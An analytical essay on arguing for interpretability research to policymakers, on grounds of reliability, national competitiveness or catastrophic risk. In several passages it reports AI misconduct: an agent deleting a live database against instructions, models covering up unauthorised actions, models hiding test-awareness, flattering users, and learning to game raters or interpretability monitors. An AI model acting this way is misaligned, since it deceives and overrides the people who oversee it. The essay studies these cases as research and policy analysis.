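# Should AI Safety Advocates Argue for Interpretability on Grounds of Reliability and Competitiveness?

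## What interpretability is and the two cases made for it

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does, especially by examining the computations inside it. People give two main reasons for supporting it. Some say that hospitals, banks and armies will trust AI only when its makers understand it, and that the first firms and countries to reach that understanding will gain an advantage over their rivals. Others say that examining a model's internals may be the only way to learn that it is dangerous before it does something irreversible.

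Many safety advocates, meaning people and organisations that seek AI policy mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, support interpretability research for that reason but argue for it to governments and companies on grounds of reliability and national competitiveness. Those arguments fit existing US policy, since the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists investment in interpretability under the same pillar as faster AI adoption. People who share the advocates' fears disagree about whether arguing this way is sensible or entirely honest.

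### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

Ordinary software does what a programmer told it to do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed in tipping. To make a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure. The procedure feeds text into the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. After trillions of words, the network can write essays and computer code, though nobody has chosen any of the individual numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that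 developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

A developer can print out every parameter of a network and every activation (the intermediate numbers it computes while handling a particular input). The network is still opaque because these numbers have no labels, and the computation may not follow any method a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a toy network that other researchers trained only on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. A person would do it with simple carries, but the network had learned to use Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and the researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

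Some tools explain a model's output without examining its internals. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, use the word "explainability" for any readable justification of an output, whether or not it matches the real computation. They work for a company in this business, but the experiment they cite shows that such explanations can mislead. Researchers built a model that made decisions using a sensitive trait such as race, and rigged it so that SHAP, a popular explanation tool, attributed the decisions to a less sensitive trait such as age.

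### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For example, to test whether a model represents a request as harmful, a researcher labels a set of requests as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new requests, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this as one of the method's two main weaknesses, since a probe detects correlation rather than causation. The other is that a probe can find only what researchers already thought to look for and could define well enough to label.

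Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round that second limit. Early researchers had hoped to read a network neuron by neuron, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rebuilds each list of activations x as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

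x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where n is very large and training pushes all but a few of the weights f to zero for any given input. Researchers then look at which texts switch a direction on and give it a name. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these "features" in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, by Amodei's account. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up artificially, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature had a causal role.

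Most features are less tidy. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes one that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S". It responded to "stream", "send" and "stair" but very often failed to respond to "short". More recently, researchers have disputed whether the untangling was necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. He estimates from preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of what its neurons respond to can be explained by one main function per neuron. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, partly support it.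 In their tests, plain neurons were better than keyword search at spotting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some step of reasoning. When a model that Anthropic studied was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a "Dallas" feature, which activated a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin". To find a circuit, researchers pick a task, break the network into parts, and swap in activations from a different prompt, one part at a time, to see which swaps change the answer. They then guess what role each part that matters plays and test the guesses. The results can make the method look better than it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that researchers have mostly chosen simple tasks, and that a circuit that describes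 a model's average behaviour well may describe any single answer badly.

More recent work tries to turn activations into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions, though it does not directly reward accuracy. Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its written output.

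### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its users want in the conditions where they use it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or buying things. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they ask whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in wording or a broken tool, whether its confidence matches its success rate, and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose.

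Reliability and safety coincide in one of their examples. An AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The user wanted the database left alone, so doing what the user wanted would also have been safe.

Elsewhere, a system can have either reliability or safety without the other. In a Communications of the ACM column, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a chemical plant that is reliable but unsafe, because it consistently makes its product while polluting everything around it. A model that always gives correct instructions to someone building a weapon is also reliable but unsafe. An agent that puts a list in the wrong order one time in five is unreliable, but it will probably never hurt anyone.

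Averages make the gap worse. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with severity running from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a serious one. Take an agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of its tasks and another that commits a serious one in 1%. Both score 0.99, though most people would much rather employ the first. The researchers know about the problem. They report frequency and severity separately as well, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score altogether, on the grounds that a rare disaster disappears when one averages it with everything else. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally: most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

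In work on reliability, though, "catastrophic" can mean deleted files, while safety advocates use "catastrophic risk" to mean the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm of similar scale. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate attacks and alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. That is reasonable for a study of everyday performance, but it means that a deceptive model, one that behaves well when it expects to be checked and pursues other goals when it does not, could score very well.

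Competitiveness is a looser idea. For a firm it means winning customers from rivals, and for a country it means having the leading AI industry and using AI in its economy and armed forces sooner than others do. President Trump's Executive Order 14179, which ARI (2025) quotes in its advice to the White House, lists economic competitiveness and national security among the purposes of American dominance in AI. A more reliable product usually helps a firm compete, but a quicker release with less testing might also help.

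### The two arguments

According to the adoption argument, firms and public agencies hold back from using AI where mistakes have serious consequences, because nobody can explain why a model errs or set firm limits on what it will do. Interpretability would let developers find and fix the causes of errors, so AI would spread into more valuable uses, and whoever achieved this first would gain an advantage. Amodei makes a version of this argument, as does the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

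The risk argument is that training could produce a system that deceives people or seeks power, because nobody specifies what a network learns. Such a system might pass any test it recognised as one. Examining its internal computations could reveal tendencies that its behaviour hides, while there is still time to act.

The evidence for the risk argument has grown quickly. When Amodei wrote, he conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, cites AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. This doesn't establish that any model has a lasting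 hidden plan, but it makes it harder to rely on good behaviour as proof of good aims.

The adoption argument and the risk argument can both be right, and the same research can serve both, but they imply different standards for success. A bank that wants fewer errors will be satisfied with a tool that removes most of them, while someone worried about a deceptive model needs a tool that works on the one model whose behaviour shows no sign of deception.

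### What an advocate has to decide

Debates about these arguments tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the adoption argument is true, which depends on whether opacity keeps customers away and whether interpretability improves products more than cheaper methods would. The second is whether the argument persuades people, which can only be learned by studying audiences because persuasiveness doesn't depend on soundness. The third is whether someone moved by the risk argument should lead with the adoption argument, and the answer may be no even if the adoption argument is both true and persuasive. Officials may accept a true argument about competitiveness and then fund research that doesn't help against deceptive models. Or an advocate may find that the argument persuades people but not believe it, in which case its success is irrelevant.

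An advocate has roughly four options:

- Lead with adoption and omit the risk. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, come close. They open with American dominance, and mention the fear that superhuman AI will be beyond human understanding only to reject it. They may well mean exactly what they say, so this is an example of the framing and not of anyone hiding a motive.
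- Lead with adoption and state the risk. The Federation of American Scientists memo, whose author held an AI safety policy fellowship, puts US leadership in its title and includes a sentence on models that might scheme against their users.
- Give both equal weight. ARI's primer asks for public money because poor understanding threatens people's ability to check a model's alignment and its reliability.
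- Argue from risk alone. Amodei's January 2026 essay, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports it, warned that superhuman AI could do damage on the scale of a civilisation. The warning concerned AI in general, but an advocate could ask for interpretability funding on that ground and no other.

Critics say that putting adoption first carries three risks. Researchers may drift from detecting deceptive models to fixing the faults that customers complain about. Advocates may lose credibility if their audience discovers that their real reason differed from the one they gave. And a government that backed interpretability because it was profitable may see no reason to require it of companies once it no longer is.

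## The adoption argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the adoption argument rests on three premises:

1. Opacity keeps AI out of uses in which it would be valuable.
2. Interpretability research can remove that obstacle.
3. Whoever leads in interpretability gains an advantage over rivals.

If all three premises hold, a firm or country that wants to lead in AI has a selfish reason to pay for interpretability, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. Three texts from 2025 make this argument, though none lays it out this way.

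### Who made the argument, and what they asked for

Amodei's essay puts risk first. It starts with models that might deceive people or seek power, then turns to users who might get help with biological or cyber weapons, and only later to customers in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work who avoid opaque AI. This order fits his timetable, since he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, while interpretability would need five to ten years to become a dependable diagnostic tool. To close the gap, he asked companies and academics to do more interpretability research and governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, though he thought it too early to mandate interpretability tests. He also wanted the US to keep advanced chips from China, because that might give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they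 could use to get interpretability working.

He also had a commercial interest, and said so. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that pay for explanations, and that competitors who didn't like this should invest in interpretability too. He was half joking, but he was using rivals' fear of losing business to get them to do something he wanted mainly for other reasons.

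The Federation of American Scientists memo reverses the order. It mentions scheming models at the end of a list of weaknesses, after outdated facts, leaked secrets and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Yet its author shares Amodei's worry that if human-level systems arrive before anyone can interpret them, officials will have to either deploy systems they don't understand or fall behind. The author wrote the memo during a six-month, part-time fellowship and thanks several interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

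The memo recommends that the government name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national AI research plan and support it with grants, prizes and tax credits. Agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would attack systems meant for national security work and then try to fix the weaknesses they found. Finally, agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would count a model's opacity as part of its cost. The author admits this last proposal requires a ranking of models by interpretability, which is currently hard to define.

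Bau and colleagues sent their submission to the White House in March 2025, while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. David Bau, of Northeastern University, directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a facility that lets researchers run experiments inside a model without copying its parameters. His co-authors include Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire; Sarah Schwettmann, co-founder of Transluce, a non-profit lab that audits models under contract to AI companies and governments; and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs an alignment group at MIT. The submission opens with dominance but is mainly about access. They argue that American companies keep their models closed, which holds back the research that would let the US stay ahead. They ask for sustained funding for interpretability, including Bau's facility; a standards group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology;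 and government computing power reserved for the field.

So two of the four stood to gain fairly directly from what they recommended. They state their affiliations openly, and the people who know a field best usually work in it. But they also assure the White House that humans can come to understand superhuman AI, and an official would want a second opinion on that.

### Does opacity keep AI out of valuable uses?

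The most concrete example is mortgage lending, where Amodei calls opacity a "legal blocker" because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, and a lender can hardly provide those by citing a model's parameters.

However, the law constrains the lending decision but not most of the work around it. A lender can use a language model to read payslips and draft letters, and a simple scoring formula to decide who gets the loan. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, list several kinds of model that people can follow from start to finish, such as decision trees and linear formulas, and note that these may predict less well. A lender that can't use an opaque model for the decision therefore loses the difference in accuracy between the best model it can explain and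 the best model it can't. That difference may be worth a lot of money for some loans and almost nothing for others.

For the general claim, the Federation of American Scientists memo relies on the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that published its final report in 2021. The commission warned that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in ways that could do serious damage, leaders will not adopt them and operators, Congress and the public will not support them. This warning is about unreliability. The memo extends it to opacity by adding that people who can't see inside a system can't be sure it is reliable. That is partly right, but a long record of good performance can also reassure a buyer, and it is the only evidence most buyers of most products have.

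Five years after the warning, people use opaque models in many settings where mistakes have serious consequences. Tatsat and Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, write that financial institutions already use AI in risk management, fraud detection, credit scoring and trading, often with black-box models. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that high-stakes finance doesn't use them. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the US military's Maven system had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, and The Next Web reported that the system ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The commission had expected soldiers and their commanders to be among those who would refuse to use such models.

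A defender of the premise may be right that adoption would have been wider still if anyone had understood the models. But if buyers go ahead regardless, people come to depend on systems nobody can explain. That dependence is a more pressing reason for interpretability, and it belongs with the risk argument. An official who hears that opacity holds AI back, and then sees AI everywhere, may conclude that opacity is no longer a problem.

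The evidence about what stops buyers is thin, and much of it comes from people offering a solution. According to Bochman's notes on an April 2026 talk, *Beyond the black box* (2026), Tatsat said that many AI pilots never reach production because organisations lack confidence in how the models behave, and that their leaders often blame poor explainability. A Risk.net profile, *The MIT professor giving LLMs a ‘brain scan’*, also reports that difficulty in interpreting models often holds investors back. In a paper by the consultancy Deloitte, the prediction that interpretability will become essential in regulated industries comes from Anthropic's own head of applied AI.

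Another Risk.net report, listed under *Large language models (LLMs)*, covers an industry event and gives a different diagnosis, that the models are capable but banks lack the platform and governance to run AI agents safely. These accounts may describe the same worry in different words. A manager who won't trust a model they can't explain may simply have seen it make too many mistakes, in which case a more accurate model would be enough. A good survey would ask firms that had abandoned a project what would have changed their minds, and would offer price, error rates, data security and legal liability as answers alongside explanation. Without such a survey, the premise is best supported where a law or regulator demands reasons, and is much weaker as a claim about the economy.

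### Can interpretability remove the obstacle?

Different customers need different things from an explanation. A lender needs a reason it can give to an applicant, while a company with a chatbot mostly needs fewer wrong answers. Amodei says interpretability could greatly improve developers' ability to set bounds on the errors a model might make. This is more demanding than either need, because a bound covers every input, including those nobody has tried, and so requires a very complete understanding of the model.

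Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, doubts that such an understanding is coming. He used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he explained, speaking for himself, why he had changed his mind. He no longer accepts the reasoning behind the risk argument, that a model can fake its behaviour more easily than its internal computations. He thinks this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability would also fail. The tools reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and superposition muddles the results. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent. A researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody can say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule it out.

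Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to meet that standard for systems far smarter than people without a breakthrough, perhaps one made by AI researchers working at enormous speed. He would still use interpretability as one imperfect check among several.

Nanda's doubts weaken the risk argument more than the adoption argument, since a bank that only wants fewer errors may find a cheap, imperfect check worth having. They do count against Amodei's hope of bounding errors, and so against the safety-critical uses in which even one mistake is unacceptable.

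They also leave open whether an easier method would work as well. In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was a better first choice than interpretability for the early powerful systems. That method has since become somewhat less appealing, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples.

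Interpretability has become more necessary but not dependable. In 2025, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. With 2027 weeks away, Lindsey's team runs monitors built on its methods but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Both leading teams have also adopted less ambitious goals. Lindsey's has moved away from trying to explain whole networks, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

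Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, whom the Federation of American Scientists memo cites as sceptics, object to trying to explain a network from its smallest parts up. Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, in which researchers look for the pattern of activity that accompanies a whole concept, such as honesty, without trying to trace the underlying mechanism. One argument for this scepticism is that a faithful explanation gets more complicated as the system does, until nobody can use it.

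Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't help a government estimate how long the work will take. Potts also lists cases to rebut the claim that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013, two researchers used a new method of tracing an image classifier's decisions to build one that outperformed the best classifier at the time. The discovery of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern it has already seen, later helped researchers design better models of another type. Chatbots can now accept long documents partly because researchers carefully studied how networks keep track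 of word order.

Potts counts a lot of informal tinkering as interpretability, so his list shows that people who study networks closely build better ones. It is weaker evidence for the particular tools governments are being asked to fund. He calls safety his hardest item and concedes that he has no success story for it. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users absurdly, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no interpretability tool gave a warning.

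He then says that if his own livelihood depended on judging the risk of a model in a particular use, he would do a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and make a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. A bank's risk officer is in this position, so one of interpretability's strongest defenders would advise the customer in the adoption argument to spend most of this year's money on adversarial testing instead. He also advises interpretability researchers to "diversify away from AI safety" and win more colleagues over with practical improvements.

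The Federation of American Scientists memo lists three repairs that better interpretability might make possible: correcting an outdated fact without retraining the model, making a model forget secrets or dangerous knowledge, and blocking jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. Engineers can already do versions of the first two, but this tends to damage the model's performance elsewhere. The hope is that someone who knew how a network stored a fact could remove it with less damage. That hope is reasonable, and the memo presents it as a reason for research, a more modest claim than its title makes.

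#### What the Barclays experiments found

Tatsat and Shater's work at Barclays is an example of people inside a bank trying the argument. They ran their experiments on small open models and wrote in a personal capacity, so the experiments are demonstrations, not reports on a system that handles customers' money.

In the most substantial one, they asked Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to grade sentences about companies on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". People had already graded the same sentences by what they implied about a company's financial health and ability to repay debt. Using a sparse autoencoder, the analysts found a feature that responded to credit risk and turned it up. The model then labelled 953 "very positive" sentences correctly, up from 654, and marked down 473 to "somewhat positive", down from 769. Counting only those two labels, its accuracy on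 the "very positive" sentences rose from about 46% to 67%. It also mislabelled fewer neutral sentences as "somewhat positive", 36 instead of 132.

Adjusting one feature produced a real improvement, but the analysts compared the adjusted model only with the unadjusted one. They suggest that the method could replace laborious prompt-writing and costly retraining. Testing this would require trying a better prompt and a retrained model on the same sentences. A bank could also buy a larger model instead.

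Their hallucination detector is more ambitious, but less evidence supports it. The system measures how much of a model's internal activity comes from a couple of finance-related features. If the share falls below 20%, a threshold the analysts chose for illustration, the system looks up official documents before it answers. They demonstrate this on one question, about the deadline for filing Form 8-K, which American companies use to report major events. Without the lookup, the model answered that companies typically have four business days. The lookup produced the same deadline for most events, with more detail and a citation. This made the answer more useful, but the original answer contained no hallucination.

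One weakness of the design is that it seems better suited to detecting when a model has gone off topic than when it is wrong. A model that invents a figure for a company's debts is presumably still processing financial concepts, so the finance features would be active and the alarm would not go off.

To test for bias, the analysts scored five invented sentences from loan files by the share of active features related to bias. The three prejudiced sentences scored between 0.36 and 0.41, and the two innocent ones between 0.25 and 0.28. But one of the prejudiced sentences said outright that men repay loans more responsibly than women, which a clerk could have spotted without the tool. The hard cases in lending are decisions that seem neutral on paper but still disadvantage a group.

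Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed the two analysts for Risk.net that October about using their method to monitor AI. According to Bochman, Tatsat had told his audience in April that the field was at an early stage, that thresholds needed human judgement, and that the methods were more practical for models with public parameters than for closed commercial ones. The last limit supports Bau and colleagues on at least one point, because a bank that rents a closed model can't examine its activations even if the science improves.

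#### Tools already in service

Some interpretability tools are past the experimental stage, and the most successful, the probe, is among the simplest. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it takes far less computation than having a second language model read every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to catch misuse of Google's chatbot. *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on software for running such tools alongside a model, cites the use of probes in the public version of Gemini and a system that Goodfire built for the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal data.

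Engineers are now working on the practical problems of running probes for real customers. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for probes that run inside a busy service, where one pass through the model may handle fragments of many people's requests at once. The operator has to decide whether the service should release or block an answer when a probe responds too slowly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that tiny differences in arithmetic between computer set-ups did not disrupt those that read a fixed prompt.

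This is good evidence that interpretability can make AI products cheaper to monitor, but it is not quite the evidence needed for the adoption argument, because Google offered Gemini to the public without waiting for probes. To support the premise properly, an advocate would need a case in which a hospital or regulator refused an AI system because nobody could explain it, then accepted it because interpretability researchers could.

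### Does the leader gain an advantage?

Bau and colleagues argue for the third premise mainly by analogy. They write that modern drug companies dominate because they understand genes and chemistry, rather than breeding new species blindly or guessing at medicines, and that the same will be true in AI. The comparison has some force, but medicine also has counterexamples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and its makers did well during that time.

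Their other analogy is AOL, which controlled Americans' access to the internet around 2000 and lost out to Google, Amazon and Meta. They argue that those companies won because they made the web interpretable to people. This is a very loose use of "interpretable". Google offered a better product by helping people find web pages, which has little to do with explaining how the underlying technology works.

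They have better evidence from scientific models. Researchers have extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, and taught them to leading grandmasters. Others have found tens of thousands of features in Evo 2, a biology model, and are searching them for discoveries about genomes. In these cases the knowledge inside the model is the product, so behavioural testing cannot replace interpretability. A company that could reliably extract such knowledge would have something valuable to sell, though Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are at an early stage.

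It is less clear that a country could keep the benefit. Bau and colleagues complained that researchers who wanted to study reasoning models were working on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own models. They said this put Chinese AI in the lead in the latest interpretability work. But anyone could download R1, including Americans. If interpretability advances through open models and published papers, the leading country's rivals can read the results too.

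#### The negative alignment tax

A broader version of the third premise covers alignment research in general. People in the field speak of an alignment tax:

alignment tax = cost of an aligned system − cost of an equally capable unaligned one

A positive alignment tax tempts companies to skip alignment in order to compete. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025) argues that the tax can be negative. It was written for a Washington audience, and the company has been meeting conservative lawmakers there. Its historical model is the F-16, which began with a group of designers who insisted on a light, agile fighter when military leaders wanted heavier, better-armed ones. Air forces around the world later bought the plane because it won fights, regardless of what they thought of the designers' theories.

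The company's main example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique to make models less toxic and dangerous. It also made them much better at conversation and at following instructions, so every leading lab now uses it, including those that give little thought to catastrophic risk. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that their alignment training had made large models more capable.

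This is a strong case against assuming that safety always involves a tradeoff. But the usual comparison, between a finished chatbot and the raw model it started from, mixes two changes. Training on human feedback teaches the model to answer questions, which customers pay for, and to refuse some of them, which customers often complain about. Measuring the alignment tax would require comparing a model trained to be helpful and harmless with one trained only to be helpful, and that tax may well be positive.

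AE Studio backs up the claim with ten research results. One reduces the loss of abilities that models suffer during RLHF, so it shrinks a positive tax. Most of the others get models to check and correct their own or each other's work. Only one uses interpretability, steering a model with features from a sparse autoencoder. AE Studio concedes that not every technique will be profitable. Companies will adopt the profitable ones without persuasion, but if protection against a deceptive model depends on an unprofitable one, the tax that matters is the tax on that technique, which an average over the whole field doesn't measure.

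RLHF is also flawed as an alignment technique because it trains models to avoid only the actions that human raters recognise as bad. A model that had learned to hide its bad actions from raters would score and sell just as well, and its makers might feel safer than they were.

Interpretability may even put developers at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei compares it to an exam that teachers keep hidden from their pupils, and warns developers against training a model directly on what their interpretability tools report. A model trained to produce reassuring readings might learn to produce them without becoming any safer, and the tools would no longer be an independent check. Developers who follow this advice must forgo a useful training signal, even when it would improve their product and a competitor is using it.

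Human feedback is also an awkward precedent for national advantage. AE Studio itself points out that labs now have to use it to compete at all. A technique that every competitor has adopted may have improved everyone's products, but it gives none of them a lead.

#### Why public money?

If interpretability gives firms an advantage, they should be willing to pay for it, and Anthropic and Google already do. The Federation of American Scientists memo responds that the national research plan exists for work that industry is likely to neglect because it may not bring immediate commercial returns. Interpretability could speed adoption and still be neglected if the returns are large but the company that pays for the research can't keep most of them. This would be true of basic findings about how networks store knowledge, since rivals can read a published paper, and of shared facilities such as Bau's.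 Taxpayers have little reason to fund a probe that lowers Google's monitoring costs, because Google would keep most of the benefit. The case for public money is strongest for research into deceptive models. A company that releases one would bear only a fraction of the harm, so it will tend to spend too little on checking for deception. Advocates who don't mention this risk when arguing for public funding therefore omit one of the best reasons for it.

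## Winning allies who do not share the worry about catastrophe

An advocate who wants public money for interpretability has to persuade officials who may never have heard of deceptive models, or who may think they are science fiction. But a senator who wants soldiers to be able to trust their software can support the same funding as a researcher who fears losing control of AI.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

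The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People agree on a particular outcome, perhaps with a modest rationale, without trying to settle their deeper reasons. In one of his examples, people support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe they have obligations to nature itself, care about ecological stability, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observes that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

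The US Sentencing Commission did this when it wrote guidelines for federal judges. Some people urged it to base sentences on what offenders deserved, and others on what would best deter crime. The seven commissioners disagreed about how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. So they gave up on a theory of punishment and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences. The guidelines were usable, though Sunstein admits that they may have preserved any ignorance or prejudice behind the old sentences.

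Such agreements suit busy people, and they let the losing side accept defeat on one decision without renouncing its ideals. Both advantages matter in Washington, where a congressional aide with twenty minutes for AI can support interpretability research without forming a view on superintelligence. But Sunstein was mainly defending the use of these agreements by judges, who must decide many cases quickly and lack a democratic mandate for sweeping theories. He accepts arguments from such theories in democratic politics, and thinks they played a part in the New Deal and the women's movement. His work explains how legislators can agree without discussing catastrophe, but it gives advocates no reason to think legislators are better off not hearing about it.

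John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, described a more demanding kind of agreement. He asked how a democracy could remain stable for generations when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. In an overlapping consensus, every group accepts the same principles of justice as morally right, for reasons that come from its own outlook. One citizen may support religious toleration because of her church's teaching about faith, and another because he agrees with John Stuart Mill about individuality. Sunstein contrasts Rawls's interest in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions with his own interest in people who disagree about principles but can agree on a case.

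Rawls distinguishes this consensus from a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it benefits, like a treaty between hostile states. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. The test is whether a group would still support the arrangement if the group became dominant.

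An alliance for interpretability would probably fail this test. An official who wants to beat China has a reason to drop the research if someone finds a cheaper way to make AI dependable, and a safety advocate has one if the research speeds up AI without helping anyone detect a deceptive model. Failing the test matters less here than it would for a constitution, which has to last for generations. An advocate who expects superhuman AI within a few years may need the alliance to last for only two or three annual budgets, and the findings would remain even if Congress then cut the funding.

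Even while the alliance lasts, the partners have not agreed on how to spend the money. Sunstein points out that Congress has often created regulatory agencies by agreeing only that their rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving others to decide what those words require. "Interpretability" is at least as vague. Suppose a programme can afford ten projects. Officials who want dependable military software might devote eight to finding out why models misidentify targets, while safety advocates might devote eight to catching deceptive models. The text that both groups supported would allow either, so a programme manager who may know nothing of the original bargain would have to choose.

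The partners' different reasons may also lead them to opposite conclusions. For example, an interpretability tool might find an ambiguous sign of deception in an American model a week before its release, when a Chinese company is about to release a competitor. A partner who supported the research because of catastrophic risk will want to delay, while one who supported it for the sake of American leadership may want to go ahead, and can truthfully say that the partners never agreed otherwise. They could decide in advance what evidence would justify a delay, but negotiating this would bring out the disagreement they had avoided.

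### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

AE Studio, the company that compared alignment to the F-16, tried to build such an alliance during 2024. Its staff published *Making a conservative case for alignment* shortly after Donald Trump won that year's presidential election. In their earlier survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), fewer than 2% identified as conservative. Few people in the field could therefore speak to the incoming government as fellow conservatives.

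They had been telling Republican lawmakers that keeping humanity in control of AI is conservative in the most basic sense, because conservatives want to preserve what civilisation has achieved. They invoked Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who insisted on thinking through nuclear war when most people refused to. They argued that an unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would, and that the US therefore had to lead in both capability and safety. They also assured the lawmakers that none of this required slowing down.

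AE Studio's staff say it helped to begin with the technical basics, including how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model. Lawmakers "consistently" reacted with alarm once they understood. Examples of weak security at AI labs and of Chinese theft of intellectual property made the problem seem more urgent. The staff learned to give people time to absorb this before asking for anything. Lawmakers then began to propose measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. They were also receptive to a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

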